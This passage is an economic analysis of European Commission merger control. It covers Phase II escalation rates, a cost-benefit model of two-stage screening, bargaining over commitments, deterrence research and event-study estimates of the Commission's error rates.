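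Published figures often leave the denominator unclear, and some are wrong. In its *Report on Competition Policy 2025*, the European Commission reported 325 merger decisions for the year. Its staff document of the same date gives 370 decisions, of which 325 were simplified. The staff figure must be right, because both documents put the simplified share at 88%, and 325 is 88% of 370.

Published figures for the simplified share also differ. The 325 simplified decisions equal 85% of the year's notifications, while Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* gives just over 90%, counting only deals that the Commission approved in Phase I. The Commission's report says that it handles approximately 90% of mergers in a simplified manner "year on year", but in the Commission's own table the share was between 76% and 78% from 2020 to 2023 and reached 90% only in 2024, after the wider rules took effect.

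Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* gives an EU "enforcement rate" of 3% for 2025, which is easy to mistake for the Phase II rate. It appears to include Phase I clearances with commitments. There were nine of those, and two Phase II cases ended during the year, which makes 11 of 384 notifications, or 2.9%.

### Why the rate may have fallen

Moving a harmless deal into the lighter, simplified procedure changes neither the number of notifications nor the number of Phase II cases, so the growth of that procedure cannot explain why the overall escalation rate fell at the same time. If the Commission had done nothing else, the Phase II share of the remaining deals would have risen. That share has instead stayed close to 7 or 8% in every period since 2000.

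The Commission had about 160 non-simplified deals a year in the 2000s and 77 a year from 2020 to 2024. Its Phase II cases also fell by about half. Some of the decline in non-simplified deals was plainly relabelling, because the Commission widened the simplified procedure in September 2023. Non-simplified deals dropped from 85 that year to 41 in 2024, although total notifications rose. The fall in Phase II cases must have another cause.

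Greater use of Phase I settlements does not fully explain the decline in Phase II cases. A 1997 amendment gave the Commission extra time to consider commitments in Phase I, and clearances with commitments in that phase rose from 2 in 1997 to 12 in 1998 and 26 in 2000. But they have since become rarer too, falling from 4.8% of notifications in the 2000s to 3.9% in the 2010s and 2.1% from 2020 to 2024. The combined share of Phase II cases, Phase I commitments and Phase I withdrawals fell from 13.1% in the 1990s to 5.6% from 2020 to 2024.

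The mix of deals has probably changed. The main turnover thresholds have not risen since 1989, so inflation and economic growth bring in deals that would once have been too small to qualify. Many of these are probably harmless. Elliott and colleagues suggest that long talks before notification may also reduce the risk of Phase II.

The Commission may also have become more lenient, or companies may have learned which deals to avoid. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, or to show how much the court defeats of 2002 mattered. Phase II openings fell by two-thirds that year, but the takeover boom was ending at the same time, and notifications dropped from 335 in 2001 to 211 in 2003.

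The decline has continued into 2026 on wider measures. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) counts three major EU investigations that ended in the first half of the year, the fewest for any first half since its records began in 2011. There was some recovery afterwards, as the European Commission's announcements up to 2 December include four more clearances with commitments, among them Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and the merger of the coating makers AkzoNobel and Axalta. None of the four appears to have gone to Phase II.

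### How Phase II ends

By May 2025 the Commission had taken 249 final decisions in Phase II. It cleared 65 deals unconditionally (26%), cleared 151 with commitments (61%) and prohibited 33 (13%). The prohibitions amount to about one in 290 of all notified deals.

Companies also withdrew 56 deals during Phase II, which these percentages leave out.

| Period | Cleared unconditionally | Cleared with commitments | Prohibited | Withdrawn in Phase II |
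|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 12 | 34 | 11 | 11 |
| 2000–2009 | 34 | 57 | 9 | 24 |
| 2010–2019 | 16 | 43 | 10 | 9 |
| 2020–2024 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 65 | 151 | 33 | 56 |

The outcomes total 305, one more than the number of in-depth investigations opened, presumably because the Commission sometimes has to decide a case again after a court annuls its first decision. Half of the outcomes were clearances with commitments, about a fifth were unconditional clearances, slightly fewer were withdrawals and a ninth were prohibitions.

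Phase II changed what happened to between 60% and 79% of the deals that entered it, depending on how many withdrawals the review caused. The lower figure (184 of 305 cases) assumes it caused none of them, and the higher figure (240 of 305) assumes it caused all of them. The true share is probably nearer the higher figure. Companies withdrew 2.1% of deals in Phase I, and Phase II can last five times as long. If deals failed at a steady pace for outside reasons, we would expect companies to withdraw about 10% of Phase II cases at most, but they withdrew 18%.

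So a deal that reaches Phase II is in difficulty, and the first review clearly identifies problematic deals better than random selection would. If the Commission picked 3% of deals at random, it would be very unlikely to find grounds for commitments or a prohibition in most of them.

The 65 unconditional clearances come to about two a year. In these cases, the companies went through months of investigation and the Commission did not object in the end. The true number of needless escalations could be higher, because some companies may have offered commitments for a harmless deal just to finish sooner, or lower, because the Commission may have cleared some harmful deals for lack of proof.

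Unconditional clearances have become rarer in Phase II. They ended 34 of 124 cases in the 2000s but only 3 of 35 from 2020 to 2024, when about a third of cases ended in withdrawal. The Commission may now open Phase II only when its concerns are strong, or it may have become harder to persuade once it has opened a case. Both explanations rest on small numbers, and the 2025 outcomes don't fit the trend. Dechert counts two Phase II cases that ended that year, and both must have been cleared unconditionally, because the Commission reports no prohibitions or Phase II withdrawals for 2025 and no commitments outside Phase I.

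The Commission issued 18 of its 33 prohibitions by the end of 2001, including five that year, but only two from 2002 to 2010. The drop after the court defeats is at least consistent with the Commission having become more cautious.

By international standards, the Commission intervenes often, mainly by requiring remedies. The OECD's *Merger control* covers about 91,000 decisions in 59 jurisdictions from 2015 to 2024. Authorities cleared 97.98% of the deals unconditionally and 1.76% with remedies, and they prohibited or challenged 0.25%. The Commission's corresponding figures for the same years are 95.4%, 4.4% and 0.25%. It required remedies two and a half times as often but blocked deals at the same rate. Its thresholds select large companies, whose mergers are more likely to raise competition concerns, so the comparison does not show that it is stricter than other authorities.

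### What the counts leave out

An escalation rate does not directly show whether the Commission escalated the right deals. If 30 of 1,000 notified deals are harmful, a regulator that sends exactly those 30 to Phase II has an escalation rate of 3%. A regulator that sends 15 harmful deals and 15 harmless ones to Phase II, and clears the other 15 harmful deals in Phase I, has the same rate. Phase II outcomes would help to distinguish the two, because the second regulator would clear more of its Phase II cases unconditionally, but they would give no information about the 15 harmful deals it had cleared in Phase I.

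The Commission's revocation figures don't show how common such false clearances are. It has revoked one Phase I decision, in 1999, and no Phase II decisions. But it cannot revoke a clearance just because its forecast was wrong, so we would expect few revocations even if false clearances were common. Finding them takes evidence from after the merger, such as prices, profits or patents, which researchers have to collect separately.

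A rate based on the number of cases also gives every deal equal weight, whatever its size. Yet one mistaken clearance in mobile telephony could cost consumers more than a hundred needless in-depth investigations would cost companies.

The escalation rate excludes deals that companies never attempted. A company may drop a merger or buy a smaller rival instead because its lawyers expect the Commission to object. Other companies sell the overlapping business before they file, and their deals are then counted as harmless. A low escalation rate may therefore partly reflect deterrence, and the 33 prohibitions understate the number of mergers the system has stopped by an amount that official figures cannot show.

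## Why a regulator would escalate few cases: the theory of two-stage screening

The Commission would catch more harmful mergers if it investigated every deal in depth, but it would also delay several hundred harmless ones each year. The two-phase system balances that benefit against the delay, and if we put numbers on both, we can work out how many deals a regulator should escalate.

### The rule for escalation

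Suppose a share *p* of notified deals is harmful. Phase I works like a medical screening test, which raises an alarm over some cases. Its hit rate, *h*, is the share of harmful deals that set off the alarm. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless deals that do so too. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the deal is harmful is

*q* = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harm is rare, even a good test raises mostly false alarms. If 5% of deals are harmful, and the test flags 90% of harmful deals and 10% of harmless ones, then *q*, the share of flagged deals that are harmful, is only 32%.

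An in-depth review costs money and time. Let *R* be the fees and staff time of the companies and the regulator, and *D* the cost of delay, such as postponed savings or key employees who leave while the deal is in doubt. Let *L* be the loss if a harmful deal goes ahead. Phase II averts only a share *e* of that loss on average, because it misses some harmful deals. The regulator should escalate a deal if

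*q* × *e* × *L* > *R* + *D*.

Escalation is justified when the chance of harm, as estimated after Phase I, times the loss that Phase II would avert (*e* × *L*) exceeds the cost of Phase II (*R* + *D*). The chance of harm must therefore exceed (*R* + *D*) / (*e* × *L*). For simplicity, the rule assumes that Phase II never blocks a harmless deal and that delay costs the same for every deal.

*L* is larger if the damage is hard to repair later. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that this is true of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the US authorities challenged only years after the deal.

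The Merger Regulation does not require officials to weigh costs this way. Serious doubts are enough to open an in-depth investigation, even if the market in question is small. Garrod and Lyons (2011) point out in *Early Settlement and Errors in Merger Control* that the EU's General Court will also uphold a prohibition when the harm affects only a very small part of a deal. The cost-weighing rule is therefore useful for judging the system as a whole, but it does not describe how officials decide.

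### An example with 400 deals

Suppose companies notify 400 deals, roughly a year's total, and 20 of them are harmful. In Phase I, officials sort the deals into groups by how worrying they look. They know the chance of harm in each group but not which deals are harmful.

| Warning signs in Phase I | Deals | Harmful deals | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Moderate | 28 | 7 | 25% |
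| Slight | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| None | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |

Suppose an in-depth review costs €15 million: €6 million for the companies' fees and staff, €1 million for the regulator and €8 million for delay. The €6 million has some basis in a 2003 PricewaterhouseCoopers study of 50 companies involved in more than 500 mergers, which Garrod and Lyons cite in *Early Settlement in European Merger Control*. Deals with an in-depth review cost the companies over €6 million on average, eight to ten times as much as deals with only an initial review. The other numbers are invented. Suppose also that an in-depth review averts 75% of the loss from the harmful deals that reach it.

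If a harmful deal causes a loss of €40 million, Phase II averts €30 million of it on average, so escalation pays when the chance of harm is above 50%. The regulator should therefore escalate only the 12 deals with strong warning signs, or 3% of the total. This delays four harmless deals and lets 12 of the 20 harmful ones clear in Phase I. Escalating the next group of 28 deals would not be worthwhile, because reviewing them would cost €420 million and avert a loss of €210 million.

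The best escalation rate rises steeply with the loss:

| Loss from one harmful deal | Chance of harm needed | Deals escalated | Harmful deals cleared in Phase I | Harmless deals held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| €40 million | 50% | 12 (3%) | 12 | 4 |
| €100 million | 20% | 40 (10%) | 5 | 25 |
| €500 million | 4% | 100 (25%) | 2 | 82 |
| €5 billion | 0.4% | 400 (100%) | 0 | 380 |

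The deals and the first review are the same in every row. A 3% escalation rate is right if a harmful deal costs €40 million, but far too low if it costs €500 million. In the last row, even a deal without warning signs is worth investigating, so Phase I has no use. Halving the cost of a Phase II review has the same effect on how many deals the regulator should escalate as doubling the loss from a harmful deal.

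A low rate also doesn't show that the first review is accurate, because a more accurate review can raise or lower the best escalation rate. Suppose better questionnaires let officials find strong signs of harm in the seven harmful deals that had shown only moderate signs. Then 19 deals show strong signs, and 15 of them are harmful. With a loss of €40 million, the best rate rises from 3% to about 5%, because the regulator now finds more deals worth investigating. With a loss of €100 million, it falls from 10% to about 5%, because the regulator no longer has to hold up 21 harmless deals to find the seven harmful ones.

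Companies pay for Phase I on every deal reviewed. If an initial review costs them an eighth to a tenth of €6 million, 400 reviews cost €240 million to €300 million. The 12 in-depth reviews bring a net gain of only €60 million, assuming a loss of €40 million per harmful deal. The study covered reviews in several countries, so a review by the EU alone probably costs less. Even so, merger review on that scale may pay for itself only if it also discourages companies from proposing harmful deals.

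### Deals that companies never propose

The example so far assumes that companies file the same 400 deals whatever the regulator does. In reality, their lawyers know roughly which deals lead to Phase II. Suppose the loss is €100 million and the regulator escalates the 40 deals with strong or moderate signs of harm. If companies respond by dropping 12 of the 15 harmful deals among them, the regulator receives 28 suspicious deals, of which three are harmful. The chance that a suspicious deal is harmful is then 11%, below the 20% that justifies an investigation.

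If the regulator judges each of these 28 deals separately, it will clear them all. Its escalation rate will fall to zero, and companies will soon notice and start proposing harmful deals again. To deter them, the regulator has to keep investigating deals like these, even though most prove harmless. Investigating a harmless deal can therefore be worthwhile, and a low escalation rate can mean either that companies fear the regulator or that they no longer do.

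*Contested Mergers and Equilibrium Antitrust Policy* (Besanko and Spulber, 1993) is an early study of approval rules together with companies' choices of which mergers to propose. Approving one merger also changes which later mergers are profitable or harmful. *Dynamic Merger Review* (Nocke and Whinston, 2010) identifies conditions under which a regulator can ignore this effect and still do best for consumers in the long run by approving every merger that leaves them no worse off in the current market. This supports the Commission's practice of reviewing deals one at a time, though the result concerns which deals to approve and not how many to investigate.

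The original model covered firms that sell identical goods. *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct‐Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke, 2025) extended the result to differentiated products, assuming that each firm has at most one possible merger. The result can fail when a firm has several possible partners. For example, a paint maker might prefer to buy its largest rival even though buying a smaller one would benefit customers more. The regulator can steer the company towards the smaller rival by applying a stricter test to larger partners.

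Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros (2008), in *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow*, modelled deterrence. In their model, companies choose how far their merger will restrict competition. A more restrictive merger earns more if it goes through, but the regulator is more likely to demand commitments or block it. Companies do not know exactly how restrictive a merger can be before the regulator does either, so they infer this from past decisions. A block takes away all the profit from a merger, while commitments take away only part. If the regulator starts to accept commitments in cases it would once have blocked, companies should propose more mergers. If it demands commitments in cases it would once have cleared, they should propose fewer.

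They tested this with data from 28 jurisdictions for 1992 to 2005, mostly from reports to the OECD. They related the number of notifications each year to the authorities' actions in the two years before, and allowed for merger waves, economic growth, stock markets and changes in notification thresholds. After a 10% rise in blocked mergers, notifications fell by 1.3% to 1.8% the following year, but commitments had no deterrent effect. In the United States, the two-year average of blocked mergers rose from 11 to 15 in 2003, which by the lower estimate would mean 4.7% fewer notifications in 2004.

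The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Seldeslachts and colleagues call the percentages an upper bound because of how they handled years without blocked mergers. In another version of the calculation, each additional blocked merger was associated with at least 43 fewer notifications, which seems a lot for one decision. The data also do not show whether the mergers that firms did not propose would have been harmful. Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts defend counting proposals in *How to Measure the Deterrence Effects of Merger Policy*, arguing that the number of proposals reflects a change in policy better than their composition does.

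The evidence for the EU alone points to a different tool, commitments in Phase I. *Deterrence in EU merger policy* (Clougherty, Duso and Seldeslachts, 2016) examined more than 4,200 mergers notified from 1990 to 2009 and found that only these commitments led to fewer notifications later. Commitments in Phase II, withdrawals and prohibitions had no clear effect. The two studies may be compatible, because the Commission prohibited only 20 deals in those two decades, probably too few for any effect to show up. A companion paper, *Effective European Antitrust* (Clougherty, Duso and colleagues, 2015), found that Phase I commitments deterred most in concentrated industries, those with an HHI above 0.2 when shares are written as fractions, which is the value for five equal firms. They did not deter mergers that were clearly good for competition.

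An investigation by itself seems to deter little. Clougherty and Seldeslachts (2011), in *The Deterrence Effects of U.S. Merger Policy Instruments*, used American data by industry for 1986 to 1999. When the authorities challenged a larger share of mergers in an industry, competitors in that industry proposed fewer mergers with each other. They found only a slight effect from a higher rate of investigation. If this also holds in Europe, the Commission could not deter many harmful deals by opening more Phase II cases and then clearing them.

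Deterrence also does harm if companies drop good mergers. In *Deterrence in Merger Review*, Froeb, Tschantz and Werden (2024) model companies that decide at each stage of a review whether to continue, without knowing what the agency or a court will do. They conclude that recent American policy changes would deter more good mergers than bad ones. This result comes from a model and is at odds with the European finding about pro-competitive mergers. De Bodt, Cousin and colleagues note that direct tests of merger deterrence remain few and partly contradictory.

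### Bargaining over commitments

In the 400-deal example, the regulator can only clear a deal or escalate it. In practice, companies can also offer commitments in Phase I, and the threat of a long delay affects what they offer. Lyons and Medvedev (2007), in *Bargaining over Remedies in Merger Regulation*, found that a two-phase procedure predictably leads companies to offer too much in some circumstances and too little in others.

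Garrod and Lyons developed this idea in their 2011 paper. In their model, the merging companies know how much of the acquired business they could keep without harming competition, but the regulator has to estimate it. In Phase I, the companies propose how much to keep. The regulator accepts if that is no more than its estimate. Otherwise it opens Phase II, which reveals the true amount and costs the companies *K* in delay.

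In the simplest version, every point of the business that the companies keep is worth the same profit, *v*. The regulator's Phase I estimate can be wrong by up to *s* points in either direction, with every error equally likely. The companies gain from keeping *z* points too many if the regulator accepts, and they lose *K* if it does not. Their best choice is

*z* = ½(*s* − *K*/*v*),

unless delay is so costly that they offer enough to be certain of acceptance.

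Suppose the two paint makers could keep 60% of the acquired business without harming competition, and the regulator's estimate of that share may be off by up to 10 points either way. If delay would cost them as much as the profit on 4 points, they bluff and ask to keep 63%. The regulator then sends them to Phase II 65% of the time, and when it accepts their offer instead, the commitments are too weak. If delay would cost them as much as the profit on 16 points, they ask to keep only 57%. The chance of Phase II drops to 35%, but when the case settles, they give up 3 points more than competition requires.

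The direction of the error depends on how the cost of delay compares with the regulator's uncertainty, not on how harmful the original merger was, because the companies bargain around the correct remedy, whatever that is. This gives a way to look for errors that nobody can observe directly. When a deal settled in Phase I, its commitments were probably too weak if it had been more likely than not to reach Phase II, and probably excessive if it had been unlikely to.

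Garrod and Lyons applied this test to Commission cases from 1999 to 2006. They classed the commitments as too weak in 11 deals, or 12% of the Phase I settlements they studied, including Unilever's purchase of Bestfoods and the merger of Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham. Excessive commitments were much more common, although in simple cases the excess may have been small. These results are predictions from a model that assumes Phase II always finds the truth, and nobody checked most of the 11 deals afterwards. The estimates pass one rough check, since the Commission unconditionally cleared six of the eight Phase II deals with the lowest predicted chance of reaching that phase.

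Their 2016 article, based on 167 cases from the same years in which the Commission had found a possible problem, supports the two main elements of the model, the cost of delay and uncertainty. They measured the cost of delay by the number of harmless markets that would be held up. Companies were 15 percentage points more likely to settle in Phase I when there were about six more such markets. They measured uncertainty partly by the number of markets where the companies had a large combined share. About 15 more of these markets made a Phase I settlement 15 points less likely. Companies that claimed efficiencies, which are difficult to check quickly, were about 50 points less likely to settle in Phase I, though very few cases involved such a claim.

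The regulator's workload also affects whether cases settle early. When the Commission had few difficult cases relative to its staff, an increase in those cases made early settlement less likely, presumably because officials could not reach a confident view in time. Above about 3.3 difficult cases per 100 case officers (the average was 2.5), an increase made early settlement more likely. Garrod and Lyons suggest that overstretched officials try to avoid Phase II because it takes so much staff time. Companies that know this can offer less to settle early.

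The evidence for weak settlements at busy times is thin. The busiest period produced 13 Phase I settlements, all notified between November 1999 and March 2000, at the height of the dotcom boom. An earlier study by Lyons and a colleague had reviewed two of them and found problems with the commitments and with the later performance of the businesses sold. Garrod and Lyons raise another explanation in their 2011 paper: companies may lose more from delay during a boom, in which case they would offer excessive commitments to settle early. A high rate of early settlement is therefore consistent with commitments that are too weak or excessive.

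Garrod and Lyons recommend a flexible budget so the Commission can bring in skilled staff when its caseload is very high. Without one, an overloaded regulator may escalate fewer cases just when its first review is least reliable.

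## Which deals are escalated and how often the sorting errs: statistical studies

The example with 400 deals used invented figures for how well Phase I separates harmful deals from harmless ones. Economists have tried to estimate the real figures from the European Commission's past decisions. They have learned a lot about which deals the Commission objects to, but much less about how often it is wrong.

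### What predicts an objection

Bergman, Jakobsson and Razo (2005), in *An Econometric Analysis of the European Commission's Merger Decisions*, used logit regression on 96 notified mergers to estimate how each feature of a case changed the odds of two outcomes, the opening of Phase II and a prohibition. Both were more likely when the companies had larger market shares, and when the Commission found high barriers to entry for new competitors or thought that the remaining firms could easily collude. Neither the companies' nationality nor the identity of the competition commissioner had a significant effect.

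*25 Years of European Merger Control* (Duso, Affeldt and Szücs, 2020) covers nearly every Commission merger decision from 1990 to 2014, or 5,109 mergers. It divides them into 30,995 markets, each a product in a geographic area, such as hull coatings in the EU. The paper studies two outcomes: intervention in a merger and competition concerns in a market. Intervention, which includes commitments in either phase, prohibitions and Phase II withdrawals, occurred in 7% of mergers. The Commission had competition concerns in 11% of markets. The paper does not study the opening of Phase II as such.

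A linear model and a causal forest were each used to estimate how much a feature of a market adds to the chance of a competition concern. The linear model assumes that the feature adds the same amount in every market. The causal forest repeatedly groups similar markets, compares those with and without the feature within each group, and averages the results over thousands of groupings. Its estimate of the effect of a high market share can therefore differ between, say, a national telecoms market and a worldwide machinery market.

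| Feature of the market | Added chance of a concern, linear model | Average in the causal forest |
|---|---|---|
| Combined share above 50% | 23 points | 12.5 points |
| HHI above 2,000 after the merger, and a rise of more than 150 | 10 points | 6 points |
| Barriers to entry | 32 points | about 30 points |
| Risk that the merged firm shuts out rivals | 18 points | about 20 points |

Suppose the Dutch paint maker has 35% of the market for hull coatings, the Spanish one 25% and the third firm 40%. The merger gives the combined firm 60% and raises the concentration index by 2 × 35 × 25 = 1,750 to 5,200. Shipyards say that a new supplier would need years to win their trust. In the linear model, the chance of a concern is 65 percentage points higher than in a similar market with none of these features. The causal forest gives lower average effects for market share and concentration, but a high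 share has a larger effect when the market is concentrated, as here.

The figure for entry barriers needs careful interpretation because Duso and colleagues took it from the Commission's decisions. Officials who intend to object to a deal have good reason to write about barriers to entry, but may never mention them when clearing one. Part of the 30 points therefore reflects how officials justify decisions they reached for other reasons. Market shares are less affected by this problem, although they depend on how officials define the market.

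The estimates in the linear column also come from only 1,444 of the 5,109 mergers, those with enough information on market shares. The rest were mostly Phase I clearances, for which the Commission often publishes few figures. The estimates therefore describe how officials treat deals they have examined fairly closely, and are less informative about how officials select those deals from all the mergers.

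Most of the evidence is against the idea that the Commission protects European firms. Some economists suspected this after it prohibited the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, which the US authorities had approved. Besides Bergman and colleagues, Duso and colleagues cite two studies that found no bias, one by Mai (2016) and one by Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018), who examined all mergers from 1990 to 2014. Duso, Gugler and Szücs (2012), in *An Empirical Assessment of the 2004 EU Merger Policy Reform*, found the opposite bias. In their sample of 368 mergers, the Commission was 26 percentage points less likely to intervene before the 2004 reform if an American company was involved, and 34 percentage points less likely afterwards.

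### Whether the Commission became more lenient after 2004

Statistical models can help show whether the Commission had become more lenient or companies had begun to propose safer deals, which the counts left open. A researcher fits a model to decisions from before the reform and applies it to deals notified afterwards. If the model predicts more interventions than took place, the Commission has changed its approach, whereas if the prediction matches the actual number, the deals have changed.

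Mai studied 341 mergers between competitors from 1990 to 2012. According to Duso and colleagues, Mai found that policy had softened slightly and that the reform cut the probability of a challenge by 8 to 16 percentage points. Because the Commission intervenes in about 7% of all mergers, a fall that large is possible only in a sample with many deals that raise competition concerns.

Mini, in *EU Merger Policy after the 2004 Reform*, identified more precisely which mergers the change affected. The Commission still challenged nearly all mergers that would create a monopoly or near-monopoly, and almost none in very unconcentrated markets, but it challenged fewer of the mergers in between. The new legal test did make the Commission somewhat more likely to challenge deals in which the merged company would not be the largest in its market, which was the gap ministers had wanted to close.

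Mergers in the middle are the hardest to sort in Phase I, so handling them differently could lower the escalation rate considerably. But Mini's data end in 2013, so they cannot explain why the rate kept falling after that.

The reasons for objecting have changed too. In the causal forest, a combined share above 50% added about 30 percentage points to the chance of a concern until the early 2000s, and less afterwards. In concentrated markets the effect fell from 31 points in 1990 to 20 in 2014, and in other markets from about 20 to 10. The effects of entry barriers and of the risk of shutting out rivals hardly changed. *The Impact of the More Economic Approach on EU Merger Decisions* (Bernhardt and Dewenter, 2024) found the same shift in the text of the Commission's decisions in 6,245 cases from 1990 to 2019, with fewer references to dominance after 2004 and more terms from economic analysis.

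It is hard to say how much of this the reform caused, because the three court defeats two years earlier encouraged the same change and the effect of market shares fell gradually.

Less reliance on a simple yardstick could make decisions harder for companies to predict. Duso and colleagues tested this using only facts that outsiders can observe before the review, such as the companies' size, their home countries and the type of deal. Their model classified 71% of decisions correctly before the reform and 76% after it. But the share of deals in their sample that the Commission cleared without conditions also rose, from 52% to 65%, so guessing "cleared" every time would have become 13 points more accurate. A measure of fit that allows for this rose only from 0.19 to 0.25, so the Commission became at most slightly easier for outsiders to predict.

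### Judging a merger by its rivals' share prices

To count the Commission's errors, researchers need an independent judgment of each merger. Most have used the share prices of the merging companies' rivals.

A rise in rivals' shares when investors hear of a merger is a sign that the deal will harm customers. If a merger weakens competition and prices rise, rivals can raise their prices too and earn more, so investors who expect this should bid up the rivals' shares. If the merger instead makes the merged company more efficient, that company can charge less or offer a better product. Rivals then lose business, so investors who expect this should sell the rivals' shares.

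Duso and colleagues illustrate the method with two deals announced on 12 November 2009. British Airways and Iberia agreed to merge, which many commentators thought would reduce competition. Shares in their main rivals, Lufthansa and Air France-KLM, beat the stock market by 6% and 5%. Hewlett-Packard said it would buy 3Com, which made it a stronger competitor to Cisco in computer networks, and Cisco's shares fell by 2%.

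The calculation has several steps. Researchers take the list of rivals from the Commission's decision and find the day on which the press first reported a rumour of the deal. They then estimate how each rival's shares normally move with the stock index of its industry, using 240 trading days that end 50 days before the rumour:

*R* = *α* + *βM*,

where *R* is the share's daily return and *M* is the return on the index. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one this equation predicts. Researchers add up the abnormal returns from 50 trading days before the rumour to five days after it, because some investors hear of a deal early, and then average across rivals, giving larger companies more weight.

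Investors also know that the Commission may intervene, so they react less strongly. If they put the chance of a prohibition at 20%, rivals' shares will rise by only 80% of what the merger would be worth to those rivals, so researchers divide the measured rise by 0.8.

Suppose the third maker of hull coatings gains 8% over this period, while its normal relation to the index predicts 4%. The abnormal return is 4%, and adjusting for a 20% chance of a prohibition raises it to 5%. In their main tests, Duso and colleagues call a merger harmful if the adjusted return is above 3%, good for customers if it is below −3%, and neutral in between. They would count the paint merger as harmful and, if the Commission cleared it without conditions, record a false clearance.

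These studies would count an intervention as needless if the Commission prohibited a merger that investors expected to be good for customers, or demanded commitments for it. Needless interventions differ from needless escalations because they include commitments that companies gave in Phase I and leave out harmless deals that the Commission cleared unconditionally after months in Phase II.

### The error rates

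Duso, Neven and Röller (2007) introduced these error measures for the EU in *The Political Economy of European Merger Control*. They examined 167 mergers from 1990 to 2002 and concluded that the Commission's decisions reflected its institutional and political surroundings as well as consumers' interests, according to *The Duration of the EC Merger Control Process* (Heim, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger, 2015).

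Duso, Gugler and Szücs extended the data to 2007. Their 2012 draft covers 216 mergers from before the reform and 152 from after it.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers that investors expected to be good for customers | 74 | 39 |
| Share in which the Commission intervened (needless interventions) | 47% | 36% |
| Mergers that investors expected to be harmful | 81 | 46 |
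| Share cleared without conditions (false clearances) | 58% | 63% |

At face value, the Commission let more than half of the harmful mergers through and interfered with more than a third of the good ones.

Before the reform, the Commission intervened in 42% of the mergers that investors expected to be harmful and in 47% of those they expected to be good. After the reform, the figures were 37% and 36%. In the terms of the screening model, the hit rate was about the same as the false-alarm rate, and a review like that would be no better than chance at picking out harmful mergers.

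The Commission did not intervene more often in the mergers that investors thought harmful. This is much more likely to reflect a flaw in the share-price measure than a complete inability by the Commission to recognise harmful mergers. The Commission objects far more often when market shares are high and new competitors face barriers, the conditions in which economists expect a merger to raise prices.

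Share prices are also very noisy over so long a period. If a company's shares move by 1.5% on an ordinary day for company-specific reasons, chance alone will typically leave them about 11% higher or lower after 56 trading days. Averaging over several rivals reduces this noise, but the results in the 2012 draft still varied between mergers by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, which is large compared with the 3% threshold. Almost as many mergers were labelled good as harmful, as one would expect if many of the labels were due to chance.

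Duso and colleagues also looked for features that make errors more likely, and their results fit this explanation. When the Commission had found barriers to entry, needless interventions were 29 percentage points more likely before the reform and 37 points more likely after it, while false clearances were 31 points less likely before the reform and 42 points less likely after it. When an American company was involved, needless interventions were less likely and false clearances were more likely. These are largely the same features that affect whether the Commission intervenes at all. We would see this pattern if the labels "good" and "harmful" were close to random, because anything that leads to more interventions would produce more needless ones and fewer false clearances.

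### How the sample affects the result

Whether the 2004 reform appears to have reduced errors depends on which draft one reads. In an earlier draft under the same title, Duso, Gugler and Szücs (2010) studied 326 mergers. They called a merger harmful if rivals' share prices rose at all, and reported errors as a percentage of all the mergers they could classify. Needless interventions rose from 22% before the reform to 32% after it, while false clearances fell from 27% to 18%. When we calculate the same percentages from the 2012 draft, the two post-reform figures are swapped, with needless interventions falling to 18% and false clearances rising to 32%.

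The difference in samples explains the reversal. Both drafts use samples with a much higher share of mergers ending in commitments than the Commission's caseload, because there would otherwise be very few interesting cases. In the 2010 draft, 60% of post-reform mergers had ended in commitments, compared with 34% in the 2012 draft and about 5.5% of all notified mergers. A sample with more interventions will contain more needless ones and fewer false clearances, however well the Commission decides.

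The later draft is the better basis for a comparison over time, because its sample has about six times too many interventions in both periods, whereas the earlier draft's has about eleven times too many after the reform. Duso and colleagues reached the same conclusions after randomly dropping Phase I cases with commitments to give the sample the right proportion of them. In the published version, Duso, Gugler and Szücs (2013) conclude that decisions became more accurate.

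Under the zero threshold in the 2012 draft, the Commission intervened in 46% of good mergers before the reform and 35% afterwards. For harmful mergers, the rate fell from 48% to 35%. The Commission therefore wrongly intervened in a smaller share of good mergers but let through a larger share of harmful ones. In terms of the screening model, the reform seems to have raised the bar for intervention without changing how well the Commission distinguished good mergers from harmful ones.

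We also can't apply these rates to the whole caseload. In the 2012 sample, roughly 29 of the 99 mergers that the Commission cleared unconditionally after the reform counted as harmful. It cleared about 1,550 mergers this way between June 2004 and the end of 2007. If the same proportion were harmful, about 450 of them would have been, or more than 120 a year. That is hard to believe because so many notified deals are between companies that barely compete.

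### Other objections, and the replies

Rivals' shares can rise for reasons unrelated to higher prices. A takeover may suggest to investors that other companies in the industry will be bought next, at a premium, or it may come when the whole industry's prospects are improving. Duso and colleagues reply that they date each merger from the first rumour and use a long period around it, so that their measure captures the surprise and investors have time to work out who will buy whom. A long period also lets in more unrelated news, but they defend it in the 2010 draft by citing earlier work that compared share prices with companies' later accounts. The two agreed when the period was long. With shorter periods, the correlation was much weaker, and for rivals it was negative.

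Critics complained that researchers in earlier studies of this kind had picked the wrong rivals, for instance by taking every company with the same industry code. The European studies avoid this by using the competitors that the Commission identified. But this method gives the poorest coverage of the many quick clearances, whose quality we would most like to know. In the data on 25 years of decisions, information on competitors is missing for 56% of markets, mainly in mergers cleared in Phase I. Rivals must also be listed on a stock exchange, and Duso and colleagues could use only 1,249 of the 2,291 competitors they identified.

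The logic also fails for some mergers between a supplier and a customer. If the merged company stops supplying its rivals, the rivals lose money and customers may suffer, but the method would count the merger as good because the rivals' share prices fall. As a check, the researchers left out all mergers of this kind and obtained similar results, although in the 2010 draft this left only 46 mergers from after the reform.

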